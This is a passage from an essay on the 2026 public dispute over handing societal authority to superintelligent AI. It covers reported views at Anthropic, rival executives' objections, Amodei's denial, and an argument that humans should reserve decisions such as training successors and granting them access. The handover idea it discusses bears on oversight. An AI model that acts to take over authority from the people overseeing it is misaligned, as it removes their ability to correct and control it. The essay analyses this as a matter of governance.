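### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars take over once the cars are safer than human drivers. An old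 Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Executives at other companies had been attacking this idea for weeks, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will run companies and governments a "silent consensus" in the industry. At Harvard in October, he said that people share it because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. But he admitted that if companies run by AI start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of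 liberalism" may have to be abandoned. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his own.

Anthropic disputed the report. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building the same kind of products. Axios stood by its reporting.

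Amodei's earlier remarks are more mixed than his reply. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he told the *New York Times* in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), finds the denial unconvincing and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes someone at a big AI company who didn't want AI to rule but could "not see any other option" after superintelligence.

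Self-driving cars are a weak comparison for the decisions A and B would have to make. Cars make millions of similar trips, so anyone can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Companies train successors only a few times, each successor is different, and a single mistake could be irreversible. Even if the system makes these decisions better than people do, there could be no comparable record to show it.

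Amodei is closer to his critics on successors than the dispute suggests. He wrote in the same reply that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, so a limit based on how much of the work AI does might already be too late. A and B could instead list the decisions that named people must make, starting with whether to train a successor and how much access to give it. They should agree on the list before the system is capable enough to advise them on what to leave out.
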